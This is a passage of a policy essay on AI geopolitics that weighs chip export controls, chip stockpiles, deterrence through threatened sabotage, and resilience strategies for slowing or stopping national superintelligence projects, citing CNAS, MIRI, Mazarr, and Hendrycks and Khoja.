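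*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the American government keep its technology from helping Chinese AI. It also recommends that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. These recommendations can conflict. If the government fully follows the first, it will have no chip sales left to threaten to cut off when it considers intervening, and the exercise may find that only more dangerous options remain. But continued sales would give China more compute by then.

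Middle powers face a similar choice. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they could question whether to keep sending AI chips to the United States if it denies them access to its most advanced models. This threat would use the same leverage as the middle-power agreement, but for nearly the opposite purpose, because the United States could meet the demand by sharing its models and still continue towards superintelligence. A country that supplies chips in exchange for access can't also withhold them to stop the project.

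Slowing a project can still be worthwhile because it leaves more time for negotiation and for research on how to control advanced AI, and it may prevent a rival from gaining a large lead. But there is little reason to think that slowing a project will persuade a determined government to stop it. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. This is weak evidence because the players faced no real consequences.

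Inducements could help persuade countries to join. Under MIRI's treaty, a country that accepts monitoring can keep using its chips, and MIRI suggests also giving members access to shared compute for beneficial uses. That offer is worth much less to a country that has stockpiled chips and thinks it can keep them hidden. It would be most attractive to countries with few chips, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

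### Is it better to be resilient or vulnerable?

Some strategists would rather give up preventive threats altogether. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side would know exactly when the other had become dangerous. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing in AI, and make their AI industries and societies more resilient. The AI industry would do this partly by hiding and dispersing facilities, hardening them against attack, and adding spare capacity.

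Stockpiles fit this approach well. A country that can manage for two years without foreign chips has less reason to panic, seize supplies or strike first when a rival threatens to cut it off. Mazarr doesn't discuss sanctions, but his reasoning counts against using them to leave a rival far behind. He wants each side to be confident that the other can't suddenly dominate it, and a severe chip shortage would make China less confident of that. A country making his promise of restraint would also need to say whether export controls count as an attack on the other side's progress.

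Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry and explicitly do not try to slow AI progress. Under a strategy like theirs, American packaging plants and mineral reserves would be more useful than the ability to cut off China. The weakness of both proposals is that resilience protects reckless projects too. If progress is sudden, a country that has made itself immune to sanctions and sabotage may be impossible to stop. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has grown rapidly, which makes it risky to rely on progress being gradual.

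Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence by arguing that vulnerability keeps both sides cautious. They acknowledge that a determined state might race anyway, but say that threats would still force it to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project. If the state also rejected inspections and negotiations, they add, these protections would show its rivals that it was making a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation.

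The argument that stockpiling takes money away from research holds for some stockpiles, such as a warehouse of idle accelerators or a reserve of lithography parts. But chips that the target buys early and installs help its research by adding compute.

A stockpile is also a much less reliable sign of a superintelligence project than an underground data centre. Companies stock up for commercial reasons, such as fear of a trade dispute or of rising prices, and a rival could easily misread this. A government that wants protection from ordinary sanctions without causing alarm could store minerals and spare parts for civilian industry, and let inspectors count its accelerators.
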